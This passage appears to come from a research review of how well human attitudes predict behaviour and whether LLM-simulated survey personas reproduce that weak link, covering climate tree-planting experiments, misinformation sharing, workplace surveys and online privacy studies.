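*Which behaviors do attitudes predict?*, the meta-analysis of 797 studies, is the largest body of evidence, and it found that attitudes predict behaviour less well when the behaviour is difficult or social pressure is strong. The average correlation was 0.41 when difficulty and pressure were both average, and lower when either was high. The curve in the table could produce both results, since difficulty moves an act towards the bottom row, where few people do it, and strong pressure to do something, such as finishing high school, moves it towards the top row, where almost everyone does.

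Ajzen and colleagues interpret the same evidence differently. In their view, attitudes predict hard acts poorly because these are really several acts, some of which depend on other people. One of the difficult behaviours in the meta-analysis was having an abortion, which requires a person to find a provider, raise the money and take time off work. A woman's general opinion of abortion is a poor guide to whether she can do these things. If an act were equally difficult for everyone, a researcher could allow for that in a forecast by knowing what share of people act. If the difficulty varies from person to person, the researcher also needs to know who has the money and the time.

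The one-disposition account also faces the objection that it is circular, because an attitude defined as whatever a person's statements and acts have in common is bound to predict those acts. But the account could turn out to be false. It requires acts to have roughly the same order of difficulty for everyone, so that people who do the hard things usually do the easy ones too. If many people went on protest marches but refused to recycle, while many others did the opposite, no single scale could describe both groups.

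### Strong attitudes and new ones

People also follow some of their attitudes more closely than others. Kraus, in *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, found that attitudes predicted behaviour better, by a relatively large margin, when people held them with certainty, recalled them easily, kept them over time or had formed them through direct experience. Attitudes also predicted behaviour better when people's thoughts and feelings about the matter agreed. On average, these differences were about as large as the difference between a correlation of 0.20 and one of 0.53.

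These may not all be aspects of a single property called "strength". Armitage and Christian cite work by Jon Krosnick and colleagues, who tested up to thirteen measures of attitude strength in three studies and found no stable structure behind them. A researcher who describes a persona as holding a "strong" attitude would have to decide whether that means the persona is certain, well informed or personally affected.

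Differences in direct experience are one reason average correlations between attitudes and behaviour are hard to compare across studies. In a 1977 experiment by Regan and Fazio, some students worked on several types of puzzle while others only saw descriptions and solved examples. All of them rated the puzzles and then had 15 minutes to play with whichever they liked. Ratings correlated with two measures of play at 0.51 and 0.54 among students who had tried the puzzles, and at 0.22 and 0.20 among those who had not.

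Across many experiments, Glasman and Albarracín found that direct experience strengthened the link between attitudes and behaviour once they allowed for other differences between the experiments. Before that adjustment, the average correlation was 0.41 where people had direct experience and 0.52 where they did not. The experiments with direct experience tended to use puzzles instead of matters that people cared about, and to let participants discover both good and bad points instead of hearing one side. Direct experience also strengthened the link in comparisons within the same research report.

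Asking people to analyse their reasons can also weaken the link between their attitudes and behaviour. In one experiment in the same collection, by Wilson and Dunn, attitudes correlated at 0.54 with later behaviour among people who only gave a rating, but at 0.25 among those who first analysed their reasons. The effect is not dependable, since a later study with only 21 people in each group found a correlation of 0.60 in both groups. With Li and Ji's personas, by contrast, beliefs and actions became more closely linked when the model reasoned first. The human participants were working out why they liked something, whereas the model was following a theory that led from beliefs to action.

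### What the averages cover

Meta-analyses have found average correlations between attitudes and behaviour well above the early results. The 42 studies that Wicker examined had a typical correlation of 0.15, according to Armitage and Christian. Kraus found an average of 0.38 between attitudes and future behaviour in 88 studies, and Glasman and Albarracín found 0.51 in 41 studies with 4,598 participants.

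The two reviews may differ because they cover different kinds of study, rather than because people have become more consistent since 1969. The studies in Wicker's review mostly compared a general attitude with a single act. Kraus's included self-reported behaviour, which tends to raise correlations, and studies whose attitude questions matched the behaviour more closely. Kraus also found higher correlations in studies of non-students, so an average from undergraduates may understate the correlation in the general public.

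Glasman and Albarracín's figure is the most striking, because they included only behaviour that researchers had observed. But they also included only attitudes that people formed during the study, towards things new to them. Nearly all the experiments took place in laboratories with college students. In 44 per cent of cases researchers measured behaviour immediately after the attitude, and in the rest they waited no more than about two weeks.

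A common procedure was to give students arguments about a new university exam, ask what they thought of it, and let them vote for or against it in a laboratory poll. Such a vote requires no sacrifice and differs little from repeating the opinion. These experiments show how well an attitude can predict behaviour when acting on it is easy, so they are a poor guide to how many trees someone will earn by doing a dull task.

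Even within this fairly uniform collection, the results varied too much to reflect a single true correlation. The usual measure of scatter was 278, whereas chance alone would have produced about 127. For example, the correlation with behaviour was 0.67 for attitudes to an act in one early experiment by Ajzen and Fishbein, and 0.09 for attitudes to the target of an act in another. Across the collection, the correlation averaged 0.58 for attitudes to an act and 0.44 for attitudes to an object or policy.

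Correlations of this size are useful, but they leave most of the variation in behaviour unexplained. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for 14 per cent of it, and one of 0.51 for 26 per cent. These figures fit the conclusion of Schuman and Johnson's *Attitudes and behavior* (1976) that the links are large enough to show that attitudes are among the important causes of behaviour, but too small for researchers to treat survey answers as an automatic substitute for observing what people do.

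### From intentions to actions

Intentions usually predict behaviour better than general attitudes do. Fishbein and Ajzen explained this with a theory in which a person's attitude to an act and the pressure they feel from others shape their intention, which then guides the act. Ajzen later added how much control people feel they have over the act. Armitage and Christian cite a 1988 review that found an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and behaviour. A later review of 185 studies found that the extended theory accounted for 27 per cent of the variance in behaviour.

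Intentions also predict condom use, even though people often make the decision at a moment of strong emotion. A meta-analysis of 96 data sets found a correlation of 0.45 between intended and actual use, which Ajzen and colleagues call respectable. They also describe a study that followed drug users, sex workers and other people at high risk of infection. Of those who intended always to use condoms with casual partners or clients, 72.5 per cent reported doing so, compared with 37.5 per cent of those without that intention. If the two groups had been the same size, these percentages would correspond to a correlation of about 0.35.

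Some of the failures occur because people usually fill in questionnaires about their intentions while sober and calm. Ajzen and colleagues give the example of army recruits who sincerely expect to be fearless in battle and then behave very differently when the bombs start to fall. More realistic questions can help, but people cannot anticipate every feeling that will affect them or always resist the ones they do anticipate.

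These correlations don't show how much behaviour changes when someone changes a person's intention. The main evidence on that is Webb and Sheeran's 2006 meta-analysis, described earlier, in which intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much.

The change in behaviour is close to what the correlation between intention and behaviour would suggest. If that correlation of 0.53 were entirely due to intentions causing behaviour, a change of 0.66 standard deviations in intentions should change behaviour by 0.66 × 0.53, or 0.35 standard deviations. The agreement may be partly luck. Habit can make people both intend to exercise and do it, which raises the correlation without making a new intention any more effective. An intervention can also affect behaviour directly, such as by making the act easier. But the calculation shows that we would expect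 a gap of this size when intentions are one cause of behaviour among several, so the gap need not mean that the interventions failed in some special way.

### Human benchmarks

The figures below can help show whether a human result is unusual for its type of study, and whether a simulation is being compared with the wrong type. For example, a persona study that measures intentions should not take Wicker's average as its target. The figures do not replace a comparison with the people whom a simulation represents.

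| What researchers compared | Human result | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| General attitude and one observed act | Correlation of about 0.15; 0.44 for newly formed attitudes to an object or policy | Wicker's 42 studies, mostly of this type, as Armitage and Christian report them; laboratory experiments in Glasman and Albarracín |
| Specific attitude and matching observed act | Correlation of 0.58 for newly formed attitudes | Laboratory experiments in Glasman and Albarracín |
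| Attitude and self-reported behaviour | Correlation of 0.08 for a general attitude and 0.57 for a specific one | Women's use of the pill, in Davidson and Jaccard |
| Intention and behaviour | Correlation of 0.53 across many behaviours; 0.45 for condom use | The 1988 review in Armitage and Christian; 96 data sets in Ajzen and colleagues |
| Change in intention and change in behaviour | 0.66 and 0.36 standard deviations | Webb and Sheeran's 47 experiments, in Ajzen and colleagues |

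## Climate beliefs and tree planting: simulated people compared with real ones

Li and Ji could compare simulated people with the real people they represented because a large international experiment had already measured both climate belief and an action that took some effort.

### The human experiment

The International Climate Psychology Collaboration, a network of 258 researchers, ran the experiment online between July 2022 and July 2023. Doell, Todorova and colleagues (2024), in *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, describe data from 59,508 people in 63 countries who passed two attention checks and a trial run of the task. Li and Ji report the same number of people but 62 countries.

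Each person received one of 11 interventions or joined a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*. The shortest intervention, which took a median of 12 seconds, stated that 99 per cent of expert climate scientists agree that climate change is happening, mainly because of human activity. The longest, which took nearly six minutes, asked people to write a letter to a child who would read it as an adult. Everyone then rated the four belief statements and nine climate policies, and said whether they would share a climate message on social media. The tree-planting task came last.

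*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) describes the task. Participants first practised on 18 two-digit numbers, marking those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, such as 27, and could not continue until they got this right. They then learned that they could plant up to eight real trees, one for each page of 60 numbers they worked through, and could stop at any point without penalty. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations*, which used the same task, adds that a page counted only if at least 80 per cent of the answers were correct. The collaboration planted 333,333 trees as a result.

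*Fear motivates and dread stalls* treats the deliberately tedious task as a stand-in for climate action, since people put up with the tedium to help the environment. But the task is a small act at the end of an online survey, and someone who does it gladly may still refuse to give up flying.

Participants completed 5.2 pages on average, and half of them completed all eight. The correlation of 0.11 between belief and action therefore means that doubters completed nearly as many pages as believers, not that worried people did nothing. Given the spread of the scores, a person 50 points lower on the belief scale completed about three-quarters of a page less on average.

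In *Machine learning identifies key individual and nation-level factors predicting climate-relevant beliefs*, Todorova, Steyrl and colleagues (2025) used 19 facts about each person and their country to predict belief and pages completed for 4,635 of the participants. These facts accounted for 57 per cent of the variation in belief but only 10 per cent of the variation in pages. Age was the most important predictor of pages, with older people completing more. Political orientation and the perceived share of climate scientists who agree both helped to predict belief, but neither significantly helped to predict pages. Politics may still matter a little, because the analysis also included people's identity as environmentalists, which overlaps with politics and could have accounted for some of its influence.

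Poor measurement doesn't explain the low human correlation either. The belief scale had an average reliability of 0.90 across countries. Even if the task score had a reliability of only 0.50, correcting for error in both measures would raise the correlation from 0.11 to about 0.16. The eight-page limit also lowers the correlation, because half the participants share the top score. But even scoring a bell-shaped measure only as above or below its midpoint reduces a correlation by about a fifth, so the limit is unlikely to have reduced a correlation as strong as the simulated ones to 0.11.

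### Three prompts

Li and Ji simulated every participant with three small, inexpensive models: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. They set the temperature to 0, so each model always chose its most likely next word. They asked about each outcome separately, using three different prompts.

The plain prompt contained only the profile and any intervention text. The second prompt added the real answers of six similar people from the same country and experimental group. These were the numbers of trees they had planted when the question was about trees, and their belief ratings when it was about belief. No example therefore showed a person's belief rating together with the number of trees they had planted.

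The third prompt made the model reason through value-belief-norm theory, which Paul Stern and colleagues published in 1999. According to the theory, people's values shape their beliefs about the environment, these beliefs create a sense of personal obligation, and the obligation leads to action. The model worked in two steps:

1. As an expert on the theory, it picked out relevant facts from the profile and judged whether the person cared more about their own status and wealth or about other people and nature. It then rated as low, medium or high how severe the person thought climate change was, how far they blamed human activity, and how much inner pressure they felt to take the environmental side. Finally, it explained how these would drive the person's answer.
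2. As the person, it answered the survey question with this analysis in front of it. The prompt told it to apply the analysis but to allow for nuance.

The third prompt thus builds a causal chain from belief to action into the simulation. A persona with three "high" ratings has an obvious reason to score high on belief and to plant many trees. The chain leaves out boredom and lack of time. The tight link between belief and planting under this prompt partly reflects the researchers' own theory, so the plain prompt gives better evidence of how closely the model links the two by default.

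The plain prompt isn't neutral, though. Besides political orientation, every profile includes the person's estimate of how many climate scientists accept human-caused climate change, which is almost a climate belief itself. This estimate helps the model a good deal in predicting how the person will rate the statement "Human activities are causing climate change". If the model also uses it to predict tree planting, the two predictions will rise and fall together. In Todorova and colleagues' analysis, the estimate did little to predict what real people did.

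Li and Ji chose the second and third prompts from five candidates by testing how closely the simulated answers matched the real answers of 5,093 people in the control group. On a 100-point scale, the simulated answers were off by an average of 23.8 points with the plain prompt, 22.9 with the similar people's answers and 23.8 with the theory. The theory prompt almost doubled the correlation between belief and action but barely changed the accuracy of individual answers, so a researcher who checked only individual accuracy would have missed the stronger correlation.

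### Links between answers and links between effects

GPT-4o-mini linked belief and action more closely than people do, with correlations of 0.39, 0.49 and 0.75 under the three prompts. Li and Ji report the same pattern for Gemini and Claude, particularly when the model reasoned through the theory.

They suggest that the models learned this from text. People usually write about behaviour as a coherent story in which someone acts for a reason, and they seldom record times when they cared about something but did nothing. Attitudes and actions would therefore agree more often in the training text than they do in life. This is plausible, but the study can't confirm it, because it examined only the models' answers and not their training data or internal workings. Statistical properties of simulated answers could also produce a tight link between attitudes and actions.

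Li and Ji also examined whether interventions changed action more where they changed belief more. They estimated the treatment effects country by country and correlated the effects on belief with the effects on action. The correlation was −0.03 in the human data. For GPT-4o-mini, it was 0.13 with the similar people's answers and 0.82 with the theory prompt.

The human figure of −0.03 deserves some caution because each experimental group had only about 80 people in an average country. The estimated effects therefore contain a lot of chance variation, which tends to hide any real relationship between them. The simulated effects are less noisy because simulated answers vary less from person to person. Noise could explain some of the difference between −0.03 and 0.82, but it can't easily explain the difference between 0.13 and 0.82, since both of those figures come from the same model and personas.

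Making climate change feel closer to home, with examples of recent local disasters, raised belief by 2.3 points, more than any other intervention, but reduced the number of trees people planted. A simulation in which larger changes in belief nearly always go with larger changes in action (a correlation of 0.82) is unlikely to produce this result.

Planting likely dropped because of the time the interventions took. Vlasceanu and colleagues found that the interventions that reduced planting were also the longest. People who had just spent five minutes writing about floods in their community may have had less time or patience left for marking numbers. When the researchers adjusted for time spent, five interventions appeared to increase planting, although some still reduced it. Personas don't run out of time, and although they received the text of the letter-writing exercises, they were instructed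 to reply only with numbers and so never wrote a letter.

### Realistic answers and inaccurate effects

With the plain prompt, all three models came within 1 point of real average belief across countries, but they were less accurate on action. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini overestimated action by 13.6 and 7.9 points, and Claude underestimated it by 12.8 (12.5 points equal one tree). For individuals, GPT-4o-mini's predictions of belief were off by 16.0 points on average, compared with 15.3 for an ordinary regression fitted to the human data. For action, both were off by about 40 points, or more than three trees. Neither could predict who would keep working, which is unsurprising given how little the 19 facts in the other analysis explained.

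The errors in treatment effects look different. For each country and intervention, Li and Ji calculated the absolute difference between the simulated and human effects, then averaged these differences. The table gives the averages in points for the plain prompt. The last column is a rough estimate of the error that a forecaster who knew every true effect would still make by chance, assuming 80 people in each group.

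| Outcome | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Claude 3 Haiku | Regression | Chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 7.8 | 6.5 | 12.5 | 3.0 | about 3 |
| Policy support | 5.9 | 3.4 | 6.5 | 2.9 | about 2.5 |
| Action | 14.7 | 16.6 | 8.6 | 7.1 | about 5.5 |

Li and Ji take the regression's smaller errors as a sign that the task was not simply too hard. But the comparison favours the regression, because they fitted it separately to each experimental group, using answers from people who had received each intervention. The language models with the plain prompt had to predict the effect from the text alone.

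A better baseline is a forecast that no intervention has any effect. The largest average effects across all countries were 2.3 points for belief and 2.6 for policy support, so that forecast's error would probably be only slightly larger than chance alone would produce. By comparison, GPT-4o-mini's error of 7.8 points on belief is poor, and it arose mostly because the model predicted much larger effects than the interventions had.

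Human experts also struggle to predict effects on tree planting. In a linked study that Vlasceanu and colleagues describe, behavioural scientists and members of the public predicted the results for the American participants. The scientists predicted the results for belief and policy support better than the public did, but neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting when compared with simple rules such as "interventions would have no effect".

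The human effects aren't a perfect standard. The researchers kept 74 per cent of the people assigned to the control group but only 63 per cent of those asked to write to a child, partly because some people failed an attention check after the intervention. If the letter group lost more of its less patient members, that could have distorted the estimated effects of the longest interventions, especially on a task that requires patience.

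#### What the other prompts changed

The theory prompt produced the strongest link between belief and action, and also the smallest overall errors in treatment effects. It cut the average error by 34 to 41 per cent, depending on the model. In one model, the error fell from 12.5 to 3.9 points for belief and from 6.5 to 3.5 for policy support, but rose from 8.4 to 8.7 for action. (The paper's text attributes these figures to GPT, but the starting values match Claude's in its table of errors.) A simulation can therefore become better at estimating some average effects while becoming worse at reproducing the correlation between belief and action across people.

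The theory prompt may have reduced the error by making the model less responsive to the intervention. Under this prompt, the model's analysis starts from the person's profile, which is the same whether or not they received a message. Since the human effects were tiny, anything that makes a persona harder to persuade will reduce the error, even without a more accurate account of why people change their minds. The improvement did not extend to action, where the link from belief to behaviour matters most.

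Showing the models similar people's answers helped them match individuals but sometimes made their estimates of the effects on action much less accurate. The error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points for Claude and from 16.4 to 36.7 for Gemini. This is odd because the six examples came from the same experimental group as the persona, so averaging their tree counts would have reproduced most of the real difference between the groups. The models must have used the examples in some other way.

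Li and Ji repeated the main analysis on two other climate experiments. The first, *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* by Tobia Spampatti and colleagues, tested six ways to prepare people to resist climate disinformation and used the same tree-planting task. The second tested two messages about scientific consensus in 27 countries and did not measure behaviour. The table shows the average error, in points, for individual answers and for treatment effects.

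| Prompt | Disinformation experiment: individuals | Disinformation experiment: effects | Consensus experiment: individuals | Consensus experiment: effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 28.1 | 26.5 | 10.6 | 2.0 |
| Similar people's answers | 21.1 | 19.3 | 10.6 | 2.1 |
| Theory | 29.7 | 4.3 | 12.0 | 2.0 |

In the disinformation experiment, the prompt that was worst at matching individuals was by far the best at estimating effects. The consensus experiment adds little here, because the errors in estimated effects were almost identical under all three prompts.

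The simulation's accuracy for individuals in a country was also a weak guide to its accuracy for effects there. In the main data, the correlation between a country's error for individuals and its error for effects was 0.22 for belief, 0.12 for policy support and −0.08 for action. Only two countries, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela, were among the ten with the smallest errors on both measures. Chance probably weakens these correlations, since a country with few participants can have a large error for effects however good the simulation is. Still, a researcher planning a campaign couldn't use a good match with a country's survey answers as evidence that the simulation would predict how people there respond to it.

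### Weakening the message

GPT-4o-mini's errors depended on the kind of intervention. It overestimated effects on belief most, by 10.1 points on average, for interventions that asked people to imagine or feel something, such as writing a letter from their future self. The overestimate was 8.1 points for interventions that gave reasons or evidence and 3.3 points for those that appealed to social norms or group values. Li and Ji suggest that an argument persuades mostly through its text, whereas an imagination exercise depends on what the reader experiences, which varies between people and is less well recorded in writing.

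To test whether the model responded to a message's content, the researchers edited three interventions in three ways: rewording the text, removing what made it persuasive, and reversing its argument. For example, the original consensus message said that climate change is happening "mainly because of human activity". The weakened version said that the causes were still under study, and the reversed version attributed climate change to natural cycles.

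Removing the persuasive parts of each message reduced the error for belief by 4.5 points for the consensus message, 2.3 for the message that more and more people are taking action, and 1.2 for the letter from the future self. For policy support, the reductions were 3.7, 1.8 and 0.3 points, respectively. The model was therefore responding to the argument as well as the topic. The error for action changed less consistently.

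The model had overestimated the effect of the original message, so weakening the message brought its estimate closer to the real effect. Li and Ji compared the estimates for the weakened texts with people's responses to the original texts, because no human participants had read the edited ones. The smaller errors therefore don't mean that the weakened texts gave more useful forecasts.

### Telling the model to loosen the link

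Li and Ji tried two instructions meant to stop GPT-4o-mini from linking belief and action too closely. In the first, they told the model that people's climate views and everyday behaviour are related but distinct, and that it should infer them separately. This hardly changed the estimates for belief and policy support, and did not consistently improve those for action.

The second instruction warned that behaviour often changes less, or more slowly, than views do, because of habit, cost and social context. The two versions of the paper give different numbers for this test. In the April 2026 version, *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong*, the warning changed the errors in the estimated effects on action as follows.

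| Intervention | Error without the warning | Error with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | 1.36 | 1.20 |
| More people taking action | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Letter from the future self | 0.24 | 0.88 |

The warning helped slightly with the first intervention and made no real difference to the second. It turned a small overestimate into a larger underestimate for the third. The later version, *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, replaces these figures but also finds the warning helped for one intervention and hurt for another.

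A general warning that effects on behaviour are usually smaller can correct a model's overall tendency to overestimate them. But it doesn't specify how much smaller the effect of a particular message is, and it makes the estimate worse where the original was already about right. To know when to use the warning, a researcher would need the human results that the simulation was supposed to replace.

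The test measured only errors in treatment effects, so it shows whether the instructions improved the effect gap, but not whether they lowered the correlation across people from 0.39. If the general instruction to stay consistent remained in the prompt, it may have worked against the request to treat belief and behaviour separately.

### One topic and three small models

Li and Ji caution that their main findings concern climate change, and that attitudes and behaviour may be more closely linked in other areas. The national samples may not represent each country's population, so the human results are more trustworthy in some countries than in others. The study deals mainly with average effects. It doesn't establish whether a simulation can identify the people an intervention would influence most, or whether a change in behaviour would last.

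The choice of models also limits the findings. All three were lightweight models released in 2024 and 2025, and Li and Ji did not fine-tune them (train them further) on examples of human behaviour. A larger or newer model might make smaller errors. So might one trained on records of what people did in tasks like this, because it could learn that climate belief only weakly predicts who will keep marking numbers.

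## Whether the tighter link appears outside climate research

The tight links Li and Ji found might be specific to climate change, or to the three small models they used. Studies of misinformation, work and online privacy cover many more models. In the misinformation and work studies, simulated people's answers were again more tightly linked than real people's, although the way the researchers combined several models probably exaggerates the misinformation result. The published scores in the privacy research don't show whether the simulated links were too tight or too loose. None of these studies compared people's attitudes with their observed behaviour.

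### Believing and sharing false claims

Choi and colleagues used three surveys to compare belief in false claims with willingness to share them, which is an intention. In the first, 486 Americans judged five health claims, such as that a copper bracelet can treat diabetes. In the second, 377 Americans judged three climate claims, including that a single eruption of Mount Etna releases more carbon dioxide than all human activity. This survey was about climate, like Li and Ji's work, but asked different questions. In the third, 708 South Koreans in 2020 judged five political claims, such as that hospitals were short of masks because the government had sent them to China.

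The models answered the two questions separately, using profiles that included each respondent's discussion partners. The table compares rank correlations, which are calculated from people's ranks rather than their scores. It also shows how much of the variation in belief and in sharing a regression on the profile could predict among people who weren't used to fit it.

| Survey | Belief and sharing, people | Belief and sharing, simulated | Predictable from the profile, people | Predictable from the profile, simulated |
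|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, United States | 0.61 | 0.93 | 7% of belief, 19% of sharing | 83% and 86% |
| Climate, United States | 0.42 | 0.96 | 10% and 21% | 76% and 75% |
| Pandemic politics, South Korea | 0.34 | 0.75 | 23% and 4% | 74% and 58% |

Changing the order of the profile, or replacing detailed answers with summary scores, moved the simulated correlations by less than 0.03.

Real people have reasons to share things they don't believe, such as amusement or showing which side they are on. Choi and colleagues cite work by Pennycook and Rand in which people shared 16 per cent of headlines despite judging them inaccurate. The simulated answers depended on little besides the profile, so such motives could have little effect on them.

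The simulated respondents' answers also depended on only part of the information supplied. Among real respondents, information about the people they talked to helped to predict both belief and sharing. Among simulated ones, removing this information from the regression made almost no difference. When the models wrote out their reasoning, they mentioned political leaning and trust in science most often and discussion partners much less. A model that bases both answers on the same few attitudes will tend to produce answers that agree, although Choi and colleagues present this part of their analysis as exploratory.

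### What averaging the models adds

To get the simulated figures in the table, Choi and colleagues ran 13 versions of the simulation, using several models with and without written reasoning, and averaged the 13 answers for each persona before computing the correlations. Averaging cancels out many of the individual models' quirks, much as adding up ten acts cancels out chance events such as a busy weekend or a broken bicycle. The human answers were not averaged in this way.

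How much this matters depends on how far the models disagreed. To find the worst case, suppose that a model's quirks on the belief question have nothing to do with its quirks on the sharing question. The lowest correlation that single versions could then have had is:

lowest single-version *r* = averaged *r* / (13 − 12 × averaged *r*)

This gives 0.49 for the health survey, 0.63 for the climate survey and 0.19 for the South Korean one. The human correlations were 0.61, 0.42 and 0.34. In the worst case, then, only the climate survey would still show a tighter link in a typical single model than in real people. (The formula treats rank correlations as ordinary ones, so these figures are approximate.)

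The true single-model correlations are probably higher than these minimums, because a model that puts too much weight on political leaning is likely to do so in both answers, which makes them more correlated. In their appendix, Choi and colleagues compare each version's answers with the human ones but don't report each version's own correlation between belief and sharing, so this can't be checked there.

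The appendix shows that simulated attitudes and behaviour can be tightly linked even when the predictions about individuals are badly wrong. In South Korea, the 13 versions' predictions of who would share the claims had practically no relation to what respondents said, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.10. The averaged predictions did no better, at 0.02. Sharing was hard to predict in this survey because few people were willing to share anything, and the average answer was 1.27 on a scale from 1 to 3. The models still ranked the personas' willingness to share mostly in line with their simulated beliefs, with a correlation of 0.75.

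### Attitudes and performance at work

*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) reports results for individual models. It uses a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees from March and April 2020, which measured their attitudes to change in their organisation, their engagement at work, and how well they thought they performed. The "behaviour" here is employees' own rating of their performance, given in the same questionnaire as their attitudes.

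The researchers gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees, which included age, education, role and length of service. Each model answered all 68 questions in a single reply, so it could make later answers fit earlier ones, which the models in the climate and misinformation studies could not do. The researchers also split the questionnaire across several prompts for five models, but they report how this changed the average scores, not whether it weakened the links between them.

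The original survey tested whether people who welcome change perform better because they are more engaged. Researchers call this mediation, and they measure it in two steps:

1. They estimate how much engagement rises with a more favourable attitude. Among the real employees, engagement was 0.42 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation of attitude.
2. They estimate how much performance rises with engagement among people with the same attitude. This figure was 0.39.

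Multiplying the coefficient linking attitudes to engagement by the one linking engagement to performance gives an indirect effect of 0.16. The total relationship between attitudes and performance, including any part that doesn't run through engagement, was 0.37. A survey taken at one time can't show that attitudes cause engagement or that engagement causes performance, but a simulation should still reproduce these numbers.

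The links at both steps were positive, as in the human data, in 36 of the 37 models, but most models got the size of the effect wrong. The median indirect effect was 0.42, more than two and a half times the human figure, and in five models it was between 0.69 and 1.19. A value above 1 can arise when attitudes and engagement are so alike in the simulated data that a regression can barely separate their effects on performance, and gives one far too much weight and the other a negative weight.

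However, the human figure of 0.16 comes from all 263 employees, while the models simulated only 100 of them. The score for those 100 people's real answers on this measure implies an indirect effect about 0.15 away from 0.16, so it was either close to zero or about 0.31. The simulated median of 0.42 is too high in both cases, but only modestly so if the right comparison is 0.31. MiniMax M3, the model that came closest to 0.16, may therefore not have been the most accurate for these 100 people.

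This study also lends some support to the worry about averaging. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė averaged the answers of all 37 models for each persona, the indirect effect was at least 0.5 from the human value, as far off as in the five worst models. They don't say whether it was too high or too low, but it was probably too high, as it was in most of the individual models.

#### Predicting real employees from simulated ones

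Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested whether regressions fitted to simulated employees could use attitudes and engagement to predict the performance of real ones. For comparison, a regression fitted to 70 per cent of the real employees explained 28 per cent of the variation in self-rated performance among the other 30 per cent, a score of 0.28. The regressions fitted to simulated employees scored −0.14 on average, and a negative score means the predictions were worse than guessing the average for everyone. Twenty of the 37 models had negative scores, and four did as well as the regression fitted to real employees.

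Exaggerated links are only part of the reason for the poor predictions. Simulated employees' answers also averaged about half a point lower on the scale than real employees' answers. A regression with the wrong intercept will predict poorly even if its slope is right.

#### Links that only the simulated employees show

The researchers also examined seven paths whose indirect effect in the human data was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. When they pooled the answers of all the models, four of the seven had a clear indirect effect. One ran from employees' thoughts about change, through their feelings about it, to their own ratings of how well they did their core tasks. Its indirect effect was 0.05 in people and 0.23 in the pooled simulated data.

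Pooling the models' answers makes this result look stronger than it is. Some models give higher answers than others on many questions, so pooling can create a link that is weak or absent within each model. When each model was analysed separately, only four of the 37 showed the path from thoughts to task performance. The median model showed two of the seven paths, and one, GPT-5.4 mini, showed six.

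A path that the human data don't confirm may also still exist. Twenty models linked thoughts about change, through feelings, to absorption in work. The effect in the human data was 0.09, so a larger survey might well have confirmed it. The simulated data overstated the effect, making it more than twice as large.

The simulated employees' answers did distinguish less clearly between related concepts than real employees' answers. By a common rule for deciding whether two scales measure different things, a third of the pairs of related scales were too similar in the human data, compared with two-thirds in the simulated data. Employees the model portrayed as hard-working tended to be good at everything a hard worker might be good at.

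#### Newer models

This weakness seems to persist in newer models. In *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), a follow-up published in October, the same researchers compared 47 models, 11 of them released after the first study. They scored how closely each model's data resembled the human data overall, including the links between scales. In five of ten product lines, the newest release scored worse than an earlier one by more than chance would explain. The newest release did not score better by that much in any of the ten.

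On the indirect effect alone, the newer models varied widely in how close they came to the human value. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was off by about 0.13 and GPT-6.1 Sol by about 0.45. These gaps are a poor basis for ranking models, since even two groups of 100 real employees differed by about 0.22 on average.

### Security and privacy

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from Li and Ji, tested how well language models simulate the way people protect their data online. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* draws 30 tests from 15 published studies of people, covering attitudes, behaviour and the relations between measures. The team ran the tests on 12 models, using personas that matched the make-up of each study's participants, and compared the overall results with the published ones.

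Eleven of the tests concern behaviour. In one, the persona sees a website's sign-up page with or without a link to a privacy policy, and chooses whether to give real or fake details. The simulated behaviour is the option the model picks in a described situation, even where the original researchers had observed what people did. The tests measure whether a feature such as the privacy-policy link changes the choices. They don't measure how closely a persona's choices follow its attitudes.

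The 15 "coherence" tests come closer. Four of them compare groups, such as older and younger people, and most of the rest correlate security attitudes or intentions with traits such as impulsiveness. Three bear more directly on the gap:

- The first follows a chain from concern about privacy, through trust and perceived risk, to willingness to disclose information, which is an intention.
- The second correlates attitudes to security with the precautions that people say they take or mean to take, as measured by a scale of security intentions.
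- The third correlates concern about privacy with self-reported habits, such as shredding personal documents.

A simulated correlation scores 100 if it matches the published one, and the score falls linearly to 0 at a difference of 0.5. If the published correlation is 0.45, simulated correlations of 0.30 and 0.60 both score 70. Across the coherence tests, the mean score was 59 and the median was 76. For a correlation, a score of 76 means an error of about 0.12. Scores clustered at the high and low ends, so the models tended to reproduce a relationship fairly well or miss it badly.

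The score doesn't include direction, so it can't show whether the models made links too tight, as in the climate study, or too loose. Li and colleagues give one example that points towards links being too loose. GPT-5 Nano scored only 18 on the chain from concern to disclosure, and one of its personas said it knew it should care about security but that reusing simple passwords was easier. A real person might well say the same, and a single explanation doesn't show the correlation across personas. But if too many personas reasoned this way, the simulation would understate the human link.

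#### A prompt about everyday trade-offs

Li and colleagues also tried a prompt based on privacy calculus, the idea that people weigh the benefits of disclosing something against the risks, and bounded rationality, the idea that they do so with limited time and attention. They told the model to answer as a typical person who makes quick judgments, values convenience, and sometimes goes along with a request because it seems routine. Unlike Li and Ji's theory prompt, which traced a path from belief to action, this prompt described what can keep people from acting on their beliefs.

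Across four models, it raised the average coherence score by 3.4 points and the behaviour score by 3.1, and lowered the attitude score by 1.9. Coherence rose most, by 6.6 points, for personas with only basic facts such as age and income, and fell by 0.8 for personas whose descriptions already covered their views on security. Li and colleagues suggest that thinking about trade-offs strengthened the relations between the measures. The scores alone can't confirm this, because loosening a link that was too tight would raise them just as much.

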